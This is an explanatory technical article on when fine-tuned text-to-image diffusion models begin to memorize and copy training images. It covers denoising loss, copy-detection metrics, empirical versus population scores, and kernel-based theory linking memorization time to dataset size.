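# Memorization onset in fine-tuned text-to-image diffusion models

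## Diffusion training, fine-tuning, and how copying is measured

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open model, was trained on more than two billion captioned images from the web. Hardly anyone can train a model at that scale, so people who want a particular kind of picture, such as one company's products or one illustrator's style, fine-tune an existing model, meaning they continue training it on a much smaller collection of their own.

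When a model is fine-tuned on a few thousand captioned images, it at first improves even on images of the new kind that are not in the fine-tuning set. If training continues long enough, some of the pictures it generates become near-copies of images in that set. Researchers call this memorization, and the training step at which it begins is the memorization onset. When does onset occur, and can any measurement detect it early enough to stop training? Much of the evidence comes from small models trained from scratch, so it may not apply to fine-tuning.

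### Noise, denoising and sampling

To train a diffusion model, one damages images and has the network estimate the damage. The training program takes an image x, picks a random diffusion time t, and draws a noise image ε whose values are independent samples from a standard normal distribution. It then mixes the two:

xₜ = αₜx + σₜε

The factor αₜ falls from 1 to 0 as t grows, while the noise level σₜ rises from 0 to 1, with αₜ² + σₜ² = 1. At a small t the result looks like a grainy photograph, and at the largest t it is pure static. The network receives the noisy image, the time t and the caption, and it outputs an estimate of the noise ε. The denoising loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

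L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E ‖ε − f(αₜxᵢ + σₜε, t, cᵢ; θ)‖²

Here n is the number of training images, xᵢ is the i-th image, and cᵢ is its caption in numerical form. The network is f, and θ are its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. E is the average over random draws of t and ε, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared differences over all values in the image. Diffusion time t is different from training time τ, which counts weight updates.

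A network that estimates the noise also estimates the score, which is the direction in which a noisy image should move to become more probable. The score equals the expected noise divided by −σₜ. The loss has no term that rewards producing new images, and a network that minimized it exactly would compute the empirical score. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) shows that sampling with the empirical score can produce only copies of training images.

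Sampling runs the process backwards, starting from pure noise. At each step the network estimates the noise, ε̂, and the sampler uses it to compute a provisional clean image, x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε̂)/αₜ. The sampler then adds back slightly less noise than before, xₜ₋₁ = αₜ₋₁x̂₀ + σₜ₋₁ε̂, and repeats. The first provisional images are blurry and establish little more than layout and color. Later steps add detail. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use 50 steps for each picture from Stable Diffusion.

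The prompt influences the image through a technique called guidance. At every step, the network estimates the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler multiplies the difference between the two estimates by a factor s. A larger s makes the image match the prompt more closely.

### The parts of a text-to-image model and what fine-tuning changes

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, so it adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image. It has three parts. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses a 512 by 512 pixel picture into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell, about a fiftieth of the original data, and a decoder that turns such a grid back into a picture. A text encoder (in Stable Diffusion a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions) converts the prompt into vectors. The denoising network, usually a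 U-Net, is the network in the loss above, where xᵢ now stands for the compressed image and cᵢ for the text encoder's output.

Full fine-tuning updates every weight of the denoising network but usually leaves the text encoder and autoencoder unchanged. For example, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, froze both when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2.1.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also leaves the denoising network's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to some of them. If W is a matrix of weights, LoRA replaces it with W + BA, where B has only r columns and A only r rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank r of 16, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of the million that full fine-tuning would adjust. The rank therefore limits how much the fine-tuned model can differ from the original. Gu and colleagues found less copying with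 LoRA than with full fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion, and more at high ranks than at low ones.

DreamBooth teaches a model one subject, such as a particular dog, from about three to five photographs. The captions pair a rare word with the subject's class, so that the model learns to associate the word with that dog. To keep the model from forgetting what other dogs look like, the training set usually also includes pictures of ordinary dogs generated by the original model. DreamBooth normally updates the whole denoising network, and some versions also train the text encoder or use LoRA to save memory. Users want the model to reproduce the dog without copying a training photograph, including its pose and background, which is difficult with so few images.

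### Following a training run

In each training step, the program computes the loss on a small batch of images and updates the weights once. A pass is one run through the whole training set, so a set of 8,192 images in batches of 16 takes 512 steps per pass. At intervals the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that step. Researchers can later generate images from each checkpoint to find out when copying began.

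The model's weights are updated using the images in the training set. A validation set holds images of the same kind that the model never trains on, and the person running the training uses the loss on them to make decisions, especially when to stop. A test set is also kept out of training and, strictly speaking, should not inform those decisions either, so that it can give an unbiased final measurement. Papers on memorization do not always use these terms this way. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) track the loss on 2,048 held-out images throughout training and call it the test loss, while Favero and colleagues do much the same with 1,024 images and call it the validation loss. In both cases the quantity of interest is the loss gap, which is the held-out loss minus the training loss at the same step.

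The loss does not tell directly how good the generated pictures are. For that, most studies use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. One feeds a large set of generated images and a set of real reference images through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and records its internal features. With m₁ and m₂ as the mean features of the two sets and C₁ and C₂ as their covariance matrices,

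FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. A low FID requires pictures that look real and that vary about as much as the reference images do.

FID does not measure originality. A model that returned every reference image once would get a perfect score of zero, and Gu and colleagues observed that FID stays close to its best value in models that copy a large share of their training data. Using a reference set broader than the training data can partly correct this. Favero and colleagues trained small models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny photographs, and compared the output with the whole collection. A model that only reproduces its own subset then gets a worse FID because its output is less varied than the reference images. Even so, a handful of copies among thousands of original images will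 hardly change FID, because it describes the whole set of generated images.

### Two ways to count copies

One direct way to measure memorization is to generate many pictures from a checkpoint, compare each with the training set, and report the copy rate, which is the share that count as near-copies. A small sample can miss rare copying. If none of 200 generated pictures is a copy, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. Deciding what counts as a near-copy is a harder problem than sample size.

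The obvious way to detect copying, a cutoff on the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images, failed when Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) tried it in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* on small models they had trained on CIFAR-10. They set a strict cutoff of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nearly everything below it was a plain blue sky or a green landscape. Such pictures are close to one another even when none is a copy. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image and about as close to many others, while a true copy was 0.07 from its original and more than 0.2 from almost everything else.

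The usual remedy is to compare two distances. A generated picture counts as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than one third of its distance to the second nearest. For example, distances of 4 and 15 give a ratio of 0.27, so the picture counts as a copy, while distances of 4 and 10 give a ratio of 0.4, so it counts as new. Gu and colleagues credit the rule to *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, by Yoon, Choi and colleagues, and say that the factor of one third is empirical and agrees well with what people see as a copy. Favero and colleagues and Bonnaire and colleagues use the same rule for the small image models they trained from scratch.

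The ratio rule misses some copies. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, a perfect copy is equally close to both, so the ratio is near 1 and the rule does not flag it. The rule may also miss a mirrored or shifted copy, because its pixels no longer line up with the original's. Gu and colleagues switched off data augmentation (random flips and similar changes to training images) in their basic experiment to avoid that ambiguity. The rule can also miss a copied figure on a new background, because the whole image can be far, in pixels, from every training image.

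For large photographs, researchers more often use SSCD, a network trained to recognize copies of an image even after edits such as a change of color. It converts each image to a list of numbers, and the SSCD similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. A generated picture counts as a copy if its similarity to some training image exceeds a threshold. Studies use different thresholds, and copy rates measured with different thresholds are not comparable. Favero and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.5 to their fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, while a threshold of 0.7 was used to select the memorized prompts that Wen and colleagues study. A picture whose closest match scores 0.62 is a copy under the first threshold but not the second.

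In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) labeled 1,500 Stable Diffusion pictures by hand and checked SSCD against the labels, using a cutoff of 0.7 for whole copies and 0.5 for partial ones. SSCD told whole copies from original pictures with 99.5% accuracy, but partial copies from originals with only 66%. A partial copy almost always scored higher than an original, so much of the error came from the choice of cutoff. They also found that SSCD can miss a picture that is nearly identical to a training image except in a small region.

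Copying is hard to measure partly because comparisons of whole images can miss copied parts. A generated image might take a car from one training photograph and a tree from another without scoring as especially similar to either. Di and colleagues therefore compare the foregrounds and backgrounds of images separately. This matters because a copied artwork in front of a new wall may do a great deal of harm, whereas a copied color gradient behind a new figure does little.

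Both criteria deliberately exclude likenesses that don't closely match any one training image. When Carlini and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an unmistakable likeness of this kind. Neither criterion counts that image as a copy, although such a likeness of a private person could still invade that person's privacy.

### Copies from deployed models

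In December 2022, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues reported in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* that Stable Diffusion v1.4 copied some of its training images. Many developers had assumed until then that models trained on enormous datasets did not have this problem. The researchers generated 9,000 images from captions in the training data and used SSCD to look for matches. About 170 (1.88%) scored above 0.5, a range in which copying was common. Some copies reproduced whole images, while others were composites, such as a sofa that appeared repeatedly beneath different pieces of wall art. The search covered only 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so the true rate was probably higher.

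A month later Carlini and colleagues reported 109 near-copies of training images from the same model and 23 from Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released. They focused on images that appear many times in the training data, so these counts show that copying happens but do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

Both results concern models as their developers released them, before any fine-tuning by users. Repetition in the training data explains much of the copying in these models. In the Somepalli study, the training images behind the closest matches occurred 34 times on average, compared with about 12 for a typical image. But models can also copy images that aren't repeated. Somepalli and colleagues trained small models from scratch on sets of 300 and 3,000 celebrity portraits, which are about the size of many fine-tuning sets and unlikely to contain duplicates. The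 model trained on 300 portraits copied in most of its output, and the one trained on 3,000 copied occasionally.

Memorization raises privacy concerns. Of the images that Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion, 58% showed a recognizable person as the main subject. Those images were already public, but models are often fine-tuned on private data. Medicine is the clearest case, because hospitals hope to share synthetic scans in place of real ones. *Memorization in Unconditional Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that a generated copy of a scan can be traced back to the patient, which defeats the purpose of generating it.

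Of the recovered images, 35% had an explicit notice restricting their use. Most of the rest had no notice, but that does not make them free to use. Somepalli and colleagues defined replication as the copying of objects, excluding style, because intellectual property disputes usually concern objects. Wen and colleagues recount that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, blocked prompts containing the word "Afghan" to keep its model from imitating a famous copyrighted portrait of an Afghan girl. Users could still generate the picture using other words.

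## The population score, the empirical score, and the drift between them

The empirical score is what a network would compute if it minimized the denoising loss exactly, and it has a simple formula. Its difference from the population score, the score of the underlying distribution, explains copying. A real network first approaches the population score and then, if training continues, drifts toward the empirical one. The formulas below hold for any training set, including one used for fine-tuning, but the experiments all used networks trained from scratch.

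### The exact minimizer of the loss

Dividing the noisy image by αₜ simplifies the algebra. The result is y = x + σε, where x is the unscaled clean image and the noise level σ can exceed 1.

Suppose the training program has produced a particular noisy image y. Any of the n training images could be its source, but the ones close to y are likelier, because they need less noise to get there. The program picks every training image equally often, so by Bayes' rule the probability that y came from image xᵢ is

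wᵢ(y) = exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖y − xⱼ‖²/2σ²)

The loss is a squared error, and the single answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. The exact minimizer therefore reconstructs the clean image as x̄(y) = Σᵢ wᵢ(y)xᵢ. The expected noise is (y − x̄(y))/σ, and dividing it by −σ gives the empirical score:

ŝ(y) = (x̄(y) − y)/σ² = Σᵢ wᵢ(y)(xᵢ − y)/σ²

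Each term pulls y toward one training image, and the weights favor images near y. Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, describe the calculation as guessing which training image lies under the noise. At high noise, many images are plausible, and x̄(y) is a blurry average of them. At low noise, the guess is easy, and x̄(y) is almost identical to one training image.

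### Why sampling with it returns training images

With the empirical score, the sampler's provisional clean image at each step is x̄(y), so a step from noise level σ to a lower level σ′ becomes

y′ = x̄(y) + (σ′/σ)(y − x̄(y))

The sample moves toward the weighted average and keeps only the fraction σ′/σ of its distance from it.

Meanwhile the weights concentrate on the training images nearest y. Suppose one image has a tenth the weight of another that is closer to y. If σ halves while y stays fixed, the exponents in the formula quadruple, and the ratio of the weights falls from one tenth to one ten-thousandth. Eventually a single image xᵢ has nearly all the weight, and from then on the sample's distance from xᵢ shrinks in proportion to the noise, reaching zero when the noise does.

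In *Memorization and Regularization in Generative Diffusion Models*, Baptista, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) prove this for samplers that add no randomness after the start. A sample can end only on a training image or at a point equally far from two or more of them. For example, with training points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the plane, a sample that starts on the vertical axis moves to the origin, while a sample that starts anywhere else ends at one of the two training points. They conjecture that a sample with a random start has zero probability of ending at an equidistant point, and their simulations support this.

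Trained networks can come very close to this limit. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) shows that a model trained on 6,000 images can produce samples that match their nearest training images almost pixel for pixel.

### Where the two scores differ

The population score s(y) is what the same calculation would give with the whole underlying distribution in place of the n training images. It does not depend on which images happen to be in the training set. Everything that does depend on them goes into a remainder r(y):

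ŝ(y) = s(y) + r(y)

Favero and colleagues work out the remainder for the case where σ is much smaller than the distances between training images. Close to a training image xᵢ, at y = xᵢ + σz, the empirical score is almost exactly −z/σ, which points toward xᵢ and grows without limit as the noise falls. The population score barely changes over such a small region, so the remainder consists mainly of a separate pull toward each training image. Bonnaire and colleagues describe the same split in terms of frequency, dividing the empirical score into a slowly varying part close to the population score and a rapidly varying part that depends on the dataset.

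An example with one number per "image" makes the difference concrete. Let the population be the standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), and let the training set consist of two points, −1 and +1. Adding noise turns the population into N(0, 1 + σ²), whose score is −y/(1 + σ²). The weighted average of the two training points works out to tanh(y/σ²), which makes the empirical score (tanh(y/σ²) − y)/σ². At the noisy point y = 0.9 the values are:

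| Noise level σ | Weight on +1 | Empirical score | Population score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.17 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| 1 | 0.86 | −0.18 | −0.45 | +0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | +0.39 | −0.72 | +1.11 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | +10.0 | −0.89 | +10.9 |

At σ = 2, the noise is so large that the choice of the two training points hardly matters, and both scores pull a sample at 0.9 gently toward zero. At σ = 0.1, the population score still pulls toward zero, but the empirical score pulls more than ten times as hard the other way, toward the training point at +1. A deterministic sampler that has reached 0.9 at this noise level will finish at exactly 1, a copy of the training point, if it uses the empirical score, and at about 0.896, a new draw, if it uses the population score.

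The empirical score also changes much more sharply than the population score. At σ = 0.1 it rises from −94 to +94 as y goes from −0.02 to 0.02, because the nearest training point switches from −1 to +1. The population score changes by only 0.04 over the same interval. *Taking a Big Step* (2025) analyzes the one-dimensional case for any number of training points and finds this irregularity when the noise is small compared with the gaps between the points. A network has to reproduce these sharp changes before it can copy, which is one reason it learns the remainder late.

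Memorization therefore arises when the noise is small compared with the distances between training images. At high noise, a network that had learned the empirical score would behave almost identically to one that had learned the population score.

Baptista and colleagues extend the formula to text-to-image models and find that, for a given caption, the average includes only the training images with that caption. If every training image has its own caption, that one image has weight 1 at every noise level. Suppose the points −1 and +1 had different captions. With the caption for +1, the empirical score at y = 0.9 and σ = 2 would be +0.025 instead of −0.17, so it would already point toward the training image when the sample was still mostly noise. In a DreamBooth set, a handful of photographs share one caption, so the score at high noise would still point toward an average of them.

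The empirical score is undefined for a caption outside the training set. The training loss does not determine what the model does with such a caption, so its behavior depends on how smoothly the network's output varies from one caption to the next. A model could therefore copy training images when given their captions but behave quite differently on a new prompt.

### How much data the exact minimizer would need

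More training images fill in the gaps, so the empirical score stays close to the population score down to lower noise levels, but the number of images required is enormous. Hunt and colleagues use information theory to derive a threshold for memorization. It becomes easy to guess which training image produced the noisy observation, and the model memorizes, when the observation carries more information about the clean image than ln n, the amount needed to single out one of n training images.

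For a population with d independent coordinates, each N(0, 1), that information is (d/2) ln(1 + 1/σ²), so n must exceed (1 + 1/σ²)^(d/2) to stay on the safe side of the threshold. At σ = 0.1, that is about 10 training points in one dimension, 100 in two and 10 billion in ten. The threshold is only a rough guide for such small problems, but it shows how quickly the requirement grows with dimension. A 32 by 32 pixel grayscale picture has 1,024 dimensions. Neighboring pixels in real pictures are far from independent, which lowers the requirement, but it is still more pictures than anyone could collect.

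Bonnaire and colleagues state the general result that the exact minimizer recreates training images unless n grows exponentially with the dimension. Strictly speaking, a sampler that runs all the way to zero noise ends on a training image for any finite n. With exponentially many images, though, it moves toward one only at the very end, when the picture is essentially complete and the final adjustment is too small to see.

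In practice, copying becomes rare at far smaller n. Networks that generate new pictures after training on thousands of images therefore cannot be computing the empirical score, which minimizes the training loss. They generalize only because they have not reached that minimum.

### Why a perfect fit is not harmless here

In supervised learning, where a model learns to predict a label from an input, fitting the training data perfectly often does no damage. For example, a large network can match every house price in its training records, including random errors, and still predict well for new houses. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. In the best-understood cases, the fitted function is the sum of a smooth part that captures the real trend and a narrow spike at each training point that fits that point's error. Predictions for new houses stay accurate because a new house almost never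 falls on a spike.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, argue that this does not carry over to diffusion models. They distinguish novelty (samples are not copies) from fidelity (samples match the true distribution). A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty but no fidelity. A model that fits the training loss perfectly copies its training data, so it has high fidelity but no novelty.

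Price records determine the fitted function only at the recorded houses. In diffusion training, however, the program adds fresh noise each time it uses an image, so the targets eventually cover the whole space of noisy images, and a perfect fit determines the function everywhere. Favero and colleagues add that the gap between the two scores has a definite structure that encodes where the training images are, unlike the random error in price records.

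The exact minimizer also does badly on new images. Given a slightly noisy version of an image it has never seen, it reconstructs a training image instead. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, calculate that in high dimensions, with n proportional to d, the minimizer's error on new data is twice that of a model that always guesses the average image. This is because the expected squared distance between two independent images is twice that between one image and the average.

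The same analysis contains an important qualification. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues study an idealized network, so wide that its weights hardly move during training, which makes it mathematically equivalent to a simpler method called kernel regression. This network goes through three phases:

- It first learns the broad correlations in the data.
- Later its training loss falls nearly to zero, because it has formed narrow spikes around the noised training images. Sampling paths miss those spikes, much as new houses do, so the model does not copy. It does not generate good samples either, because away from the spikes its score has degraded to that of pure noise.
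- Copying begins only after a vastly longer time.

A very low training loss therefore does not prove copying. It is unclear how far this applies to real image generators, since the idealized network can at best produce Gaussian patterns with the right correlations, not a realistic face.

Because fitting and copying differ, studies can define memorization by either one. *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (2025) defines it as the learned score being close to the empirical score rather than the population score. A study that counts copies may date the onset later than one that compares scores, even for the same network.

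### Networks trained on different faces

Nobody knows the population score for photographs, so researchers cannot directly measure how close a network comes to it. Instead, they can train two networks on separate sets of images from the same source, which have different empirical scores but the same population score. If both networks compute the same function, that function must reflect what the sets have in common.

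Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, ran this test on finished networks. After removing duplicates from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they trained pairs of networks for 1,000 passes on non-overlapping subsets of 1 to 100,000 images. They then generated pictures from both networks in a pair, starting from the same noise. With up to 100 training images, each network returned near-copies of images in its own set. With 1,000, the output resembled training images but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that matched nothing in either set.

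Because this test measured the networks only at the end of training, it could not distinguish between two explanations. The networks trained on 100,000 faces may have been too small to memorize that many, or they may not have trained long enough.

Favero and colleagues instead followed a single pair of networks through training, each on its own set of 2,048 CelebA faces. At successive checkpoints they generated images from both networks, using the same starting noise and the same random draws during sampling, and measured how similar the images were. For a long stretch the two networks produced almost the same faces. Then the similarity fell steadily, while each network's images grew more like those in its own training set. Favero and colleagues identify onset in this experiment by that growing resemblance to the training data, not by the loss gap or by counting copies.

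This shows the drift most directly. Before onset, neither network can have been computing its own empirical score, because the two empirical scores differ and would have produced different sets of faces. After onset, the part of the learned score that depends on the training set dominates. Network size cannot explain the change, because the same network passed through both states while training on the same 2,048 images.

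Hunt and colleagues found the same early agreement on four standard image collections, including CelebA and CIFAR-10. They also found it in diffusion transformers, which many recent image generators use in place of the U-Net. The effect is therefore not limited to faces or to one architecture.

Agreement does not prove that either network has the correct score, though. Two networks that produced only gray rectangles would agree perfectly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues define generalization as the absence of dependence on the particular training set, and they say explicitly that this definition leaves open whether the shared score is correct.

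They also checked the answer on artificial images for which theory gives the best possible result. The networks came close to this optimum on pictures made of smooth regions with smooth borders, but not on pictures of a single disk. Five numbers fully describe a disk picture: the disk's position (two numbers), its size, its brightness and the brightness of the background. At low noise, an ideal denoiser would preserve variation in those five respects and remove everything else. The trained network also preserved other patterns, even after 100,000 training images, and it fell further short of the optimum as the noise decreased.

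Hunt and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the shared function is the population score. They built a formula that reconstructs each pixel from a small patch of the noisy image around it, without training a neural network. Its output closely matched that of networks early in training. The match usually peaked after 10 to 30 passes, with a typical r² of about 0.9. The function two networks share at that stage may therefore be largely a patch-by-patch approximation, which can get skin and hair right but produce a face that makes no sense as a whole.

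The early CelebA samples have this kind of flaw. Favero and colleagues attribute it to partial generalization, in which a model has learned local structure but not yet how the parts fit together, and they support this with experiments on an artificial grammar. When trained on only 2,048 faces, the networks began to memorize before the new faces they generated were fully coherent. Their scores were close to each other but not to the population score.

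The test would also be harder to interpret for fine-tuning. Two copies of Stable Diffusion start with identical weights, so before training they generate identical pictures from the same noise and prompt. Early agreement would therefore reveal little about what they had learned from the new images. A more informative test would measure when the copies begin to diverge, and whether each copy's outputs move toward its own training images or only away from the other's outputs.

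## Why shared structure is learned before individual images

The empirical score minimizes the training loss throughout training, yet the CelebA networks first learned the structure they had in common. This is because gradient descent corrects some kinds of error much faster than others, and errors tied to a single training image are among the slowest to be corrected. Researchers can prove this only for simplified models whose training they can solve exactly, though they have also checked it in small networks. All of these models were trained from scratch, so none of the results is direct evidence about fine-tuning.

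### Learning one mode at a time

In a model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed functions, training changes only the weights. A training step that corrects the output at one noisy image also changes the output at others, usually most at similar ones. The kernel K(y, y′) measures how much the output at y changes when training corrects an error at y′.

Let e(y) be the remaining error, meaning the target minus the model's output. If the steps are very small, a limit known as gradient flow, the error changes as

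de(y)/dτ = −average over y′ of K(y, y′) e(y′)

where y′ runs over the noised training images. Training time τ is here the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a fixed learning rate it is proportional to the number of steps.

Errors at different images affect one another, but any error is a sum of patterns, called modes, that shrink independently. Averaging a mode with the kernel multiplies it by a number λ, its eigenvalue, without changing its shape. A fraction exp(−λτ) of the mode therefore remains at time τ. A mode with eigenvalue 1 has lost 63% of its error by τ = 1, while a mode with eigenvalue 0.01 takes until τ = 100 to lose the same fraction.

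An example with two noisy images shows why the model fits what they have in common well before it fits the difference between them. Suppose the kernel is 1 between each image and itself and 0.8 between the two. If the model makes the same error on both images, correcting one also reduces the other, and the eigenvalue is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. If it makes opposite errors, correcting one undoes most of the correction to the other, and the eigenvalue is (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1. At τ = 5, about 1% of the common error remains, compared with 61% of the opposite error.

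A neural network also has a kernel, the neural tangent kernel, which depends on how the network's output responds to each weight. This kernel changes during training in most networks, but in the idealized, very wide networks described earlier, the weights hardly move, so the kernel stays fixed and the solution above applies.

### Where the factor of n comes from

Favero and colleagues use this solution to estimate how long a model needs to learn the remainder, the image-specific part of the empirical score. They assume a single noise level σ and a fixed kernel that depends only on the distance between y and y′. They also assume that the training images are much farther apart than σ, so the remainder is mostly a separate pull on nearby points toward each image xᵢ.

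To find out which eigenvalues go with such a pull, they construct a test function of the same shape, which they call a scorelet:

φ(y) = uᵀ(y − xᵢ) R(‖y − xᵢ‖/σ)

Here u is a unit vector, and R is a smooth cutoff that makes the function zero beyond a distance of order σ. Along u, the scorelet is positive on one side of the training image and negative on the other. The empirical score includes a contribution from every scorelet, so a model must learn them all to fit it exactly.

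A scorelet is usually a mixture of modes. Its Rayleigh quotient Q is the average eigenvalue of the modes in the mixture, weighted by how much of each it contains:

Q = [average over y and y′ of φ(y) K(y, y′) φ(y′)] / [average over y of φ(y)²]

Both averages are over the noised training images. Only about 1/n of those images come from xᵢ and lie where the scorelet is nonzero. The scorelet is of order σ there, so the denominator is of order σ²/n.

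In the numerator, both y and y′ must lie near xᵢ, which gives a factor of 1/n², and the two scorelet values give σ². The kernel supplies the rest. For nearby points it is approximately K₀ − C‖y − y′‖^ν, where K₀ is its value at distance zero, C is a constant, and the exponent ν describes how sharply it falls off. The constant K₀ contributes nothing, because the positive and negative sides of the scorelet cancel. Only the variation of the kernel across a region of width σ survives, which is of order σ^ν. The numerator is therefore of order σ^(2+ν)/n², and dividing gives

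Q ≈ c σ^ν/n

for some constant c. Since a mode with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about 1/λ to learn, the estimated time for memorization is at least of order n/σ^ν.

The factor of n arises because the training loss is an average over n images, so an error around one image supplies only 1/n of the signal that changes the weights. The other n − 1 images contribute almost nothing to learning the sharp pull around that image. When the images share structure, however, all n of them push the weights the same way, and their contributions of 1/n add up to 1. The eigenvalues of the population modes therefore approach fixed values as n grows, and the time needed to learn the population score does not depend on n. If that score contains ever finer detail, the time needed to reach any fixed level of accuracy is still independent of n.

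The factor of σ^ν reflects the smoothness of the kernel. Training moves the outputs at two very close points almost together, so it is hard to push them in opposite directions. The exponent ν is 1 for the neural tangent kernel of a network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and 2 for the random-feature models described below. Halving the noise level therefore doubles the estimated time in the first case and quadruples it in the second.

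A larger training set delays memorization even when the model sees every image at every step. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on 128 to 512 faces with the whole training set in every batch, and the memorization time still grew in proportion to n, the number of training images. Batch size does not change an image's average influence. With batches of B images, a given image appears in a fraction B/n of the steps and has weight 1/B in each of them, so its average weight per step is always 1/n. Favero and colleagues varied the batch size from 8 to the full training set of 128 in small networks, and the memorization time did not change.

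### A worked example

Suppose the shared part of the score has eigenvalue 1 and the image-specific part has eigenvalue 1/n. The share of each part that a model has learned by time τ is 1 − exp(−λτ):

| Training time τ | Shared part | Image-specific part, n = 1,000 | Image-specific part, n = 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 100 | 100% | 9.5% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 63% | 12% |
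| 8,000 | 100% | 99.97% | 63% |

At τ = 100, both models have learned essentially all of the shared part. The model trained on 1,000 images has also learned 9.5% of the image-specific part, while the model trained on 8,000 images has learned only 1.2%. The larger dataset's model reaches 9.5% at τ = 800, which takes eight times as long.

In this example, image-specific learning begins at the first step and increases smoothly. Onset is the time when enough of it has built up for the researcher's measure to detect. A stricter criterion gives a later onset, but the time to learn any fixed share of the image-specific part is proportional to n.

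Marion and Wu think models trained on very large datasets rarely copy training images largely because, with this linear growth, memorization would take an impractical amount of training. A fine-tuning set of a few thousand images offers much less of this protection.

### The eigenvalues of a random-feature model

A scorelet gives the average eigenvalue for one chosen shape. Bonnaire and colleagues calculate the whole set of eigenvalues for a particular model, a network with two layers. Apart from scaling factors, its score is

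s(y) = A h(Wy)

where W is a matrix of random numbers that never changes, h is a nonlinear function applied to each entry, and A is a matrix that training adjusts, starting from zero. The rows of W define p random features of the input. The data consist of d independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance, and the calculation applies when d, n and p are all large.

The output is linear in A, so the model learns mode by mode. With the scaling that Bonnaire and colleagues use, an eigenvalue λ corresponds to a learning time of order p/(dλ). When p is much larger than n and n is much larger than d, the p eigenvalues separate as follows:

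- d large eigenvalues, of order p/d, produce a fast stage that takes a time of order 1, whatever the value of n. The training and held-out losses fall together, and the model approaches the population score.
- n small eigenvalues, of order p/n, produce a slow stage that takes a time of order n/d. The training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises.
- The remaining p − n − d eigenvalues all have the same value and affect neither loss.

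One simulation used d = 100, n = 3,200 and p = 6,400, which gives 100 large eigenvalues, 3,200 small ones and 3,100 with no effect. The number of small eigenvalues equals n, the number of training images, which fits the idea that the model must learn a separate correction around each image.

Between the two stages, the loss gap is close to zero, but the learned score still differs from the population score because the model has estimated the shared structure from a finite sample. In simulations, the model's smallest mean squared error fell roughly as (n/d)^−0.59. More data therefore improves the score the model can reach before memorization, in addition to lengthening that period.

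When n exceeds p, the model has too few features to make a separate correction for every image, so it cannot reproduce the empirical score and memorize the images, however long it trains. It can still overfit slightly, leaving a small loss gap, without copying. When n is below p, only the limited length of training prevents memorization. Kadkhodaie and colleagues could not distinguish these two explanations, limited capacity and limited training, by looking at finished networks. In a real image generator, the threshold depends on the architecture and the data, so comparing n with the number of weights does not reveal it.

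### Repeated noise and the slow modes

In *First Learn, Then Memorize*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trace the small eigenvalues to the way diffusion training uses each image many times with different noise. They give each training image m fixed noisy versions. With m = 1, the problem is an ordinary regression and the small eigenvalues are absent. With m above 1, the noisy versions of an image form a cluster, and new modes appear that distinguish the versions within each cluster. Learning these modes creates the sharp variation of the empirical score around each image. As m grows, the setup approaches real diffusion training, which draws fresh noise every time.

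This is consistent with the batch-size experiments. Repeated noising makes memorization possible, but in the theory the number of repetitions, m, cancels out of the learning time, which is again of order n/d. More repetitions at the same number of steps do not make memorization start earlier.

Urfin and colleagues also find that a model learns simpler shared structure first. When n is of order d, such a kernel model can learn only a linear approximation to the population score, which captures the correlations between pixels and little else. When n is well above dᵏ but well below dᵏ⁺¹, the model can learn polynomial approximations up to degree k, in order of degree, and it learns all of them before the image-specific modes. With too few images, memorization begins before the model learns the more complex shared structure. Similarly, with the 2,048 CelebA faces, copying started before the new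 faces were fully coherent.

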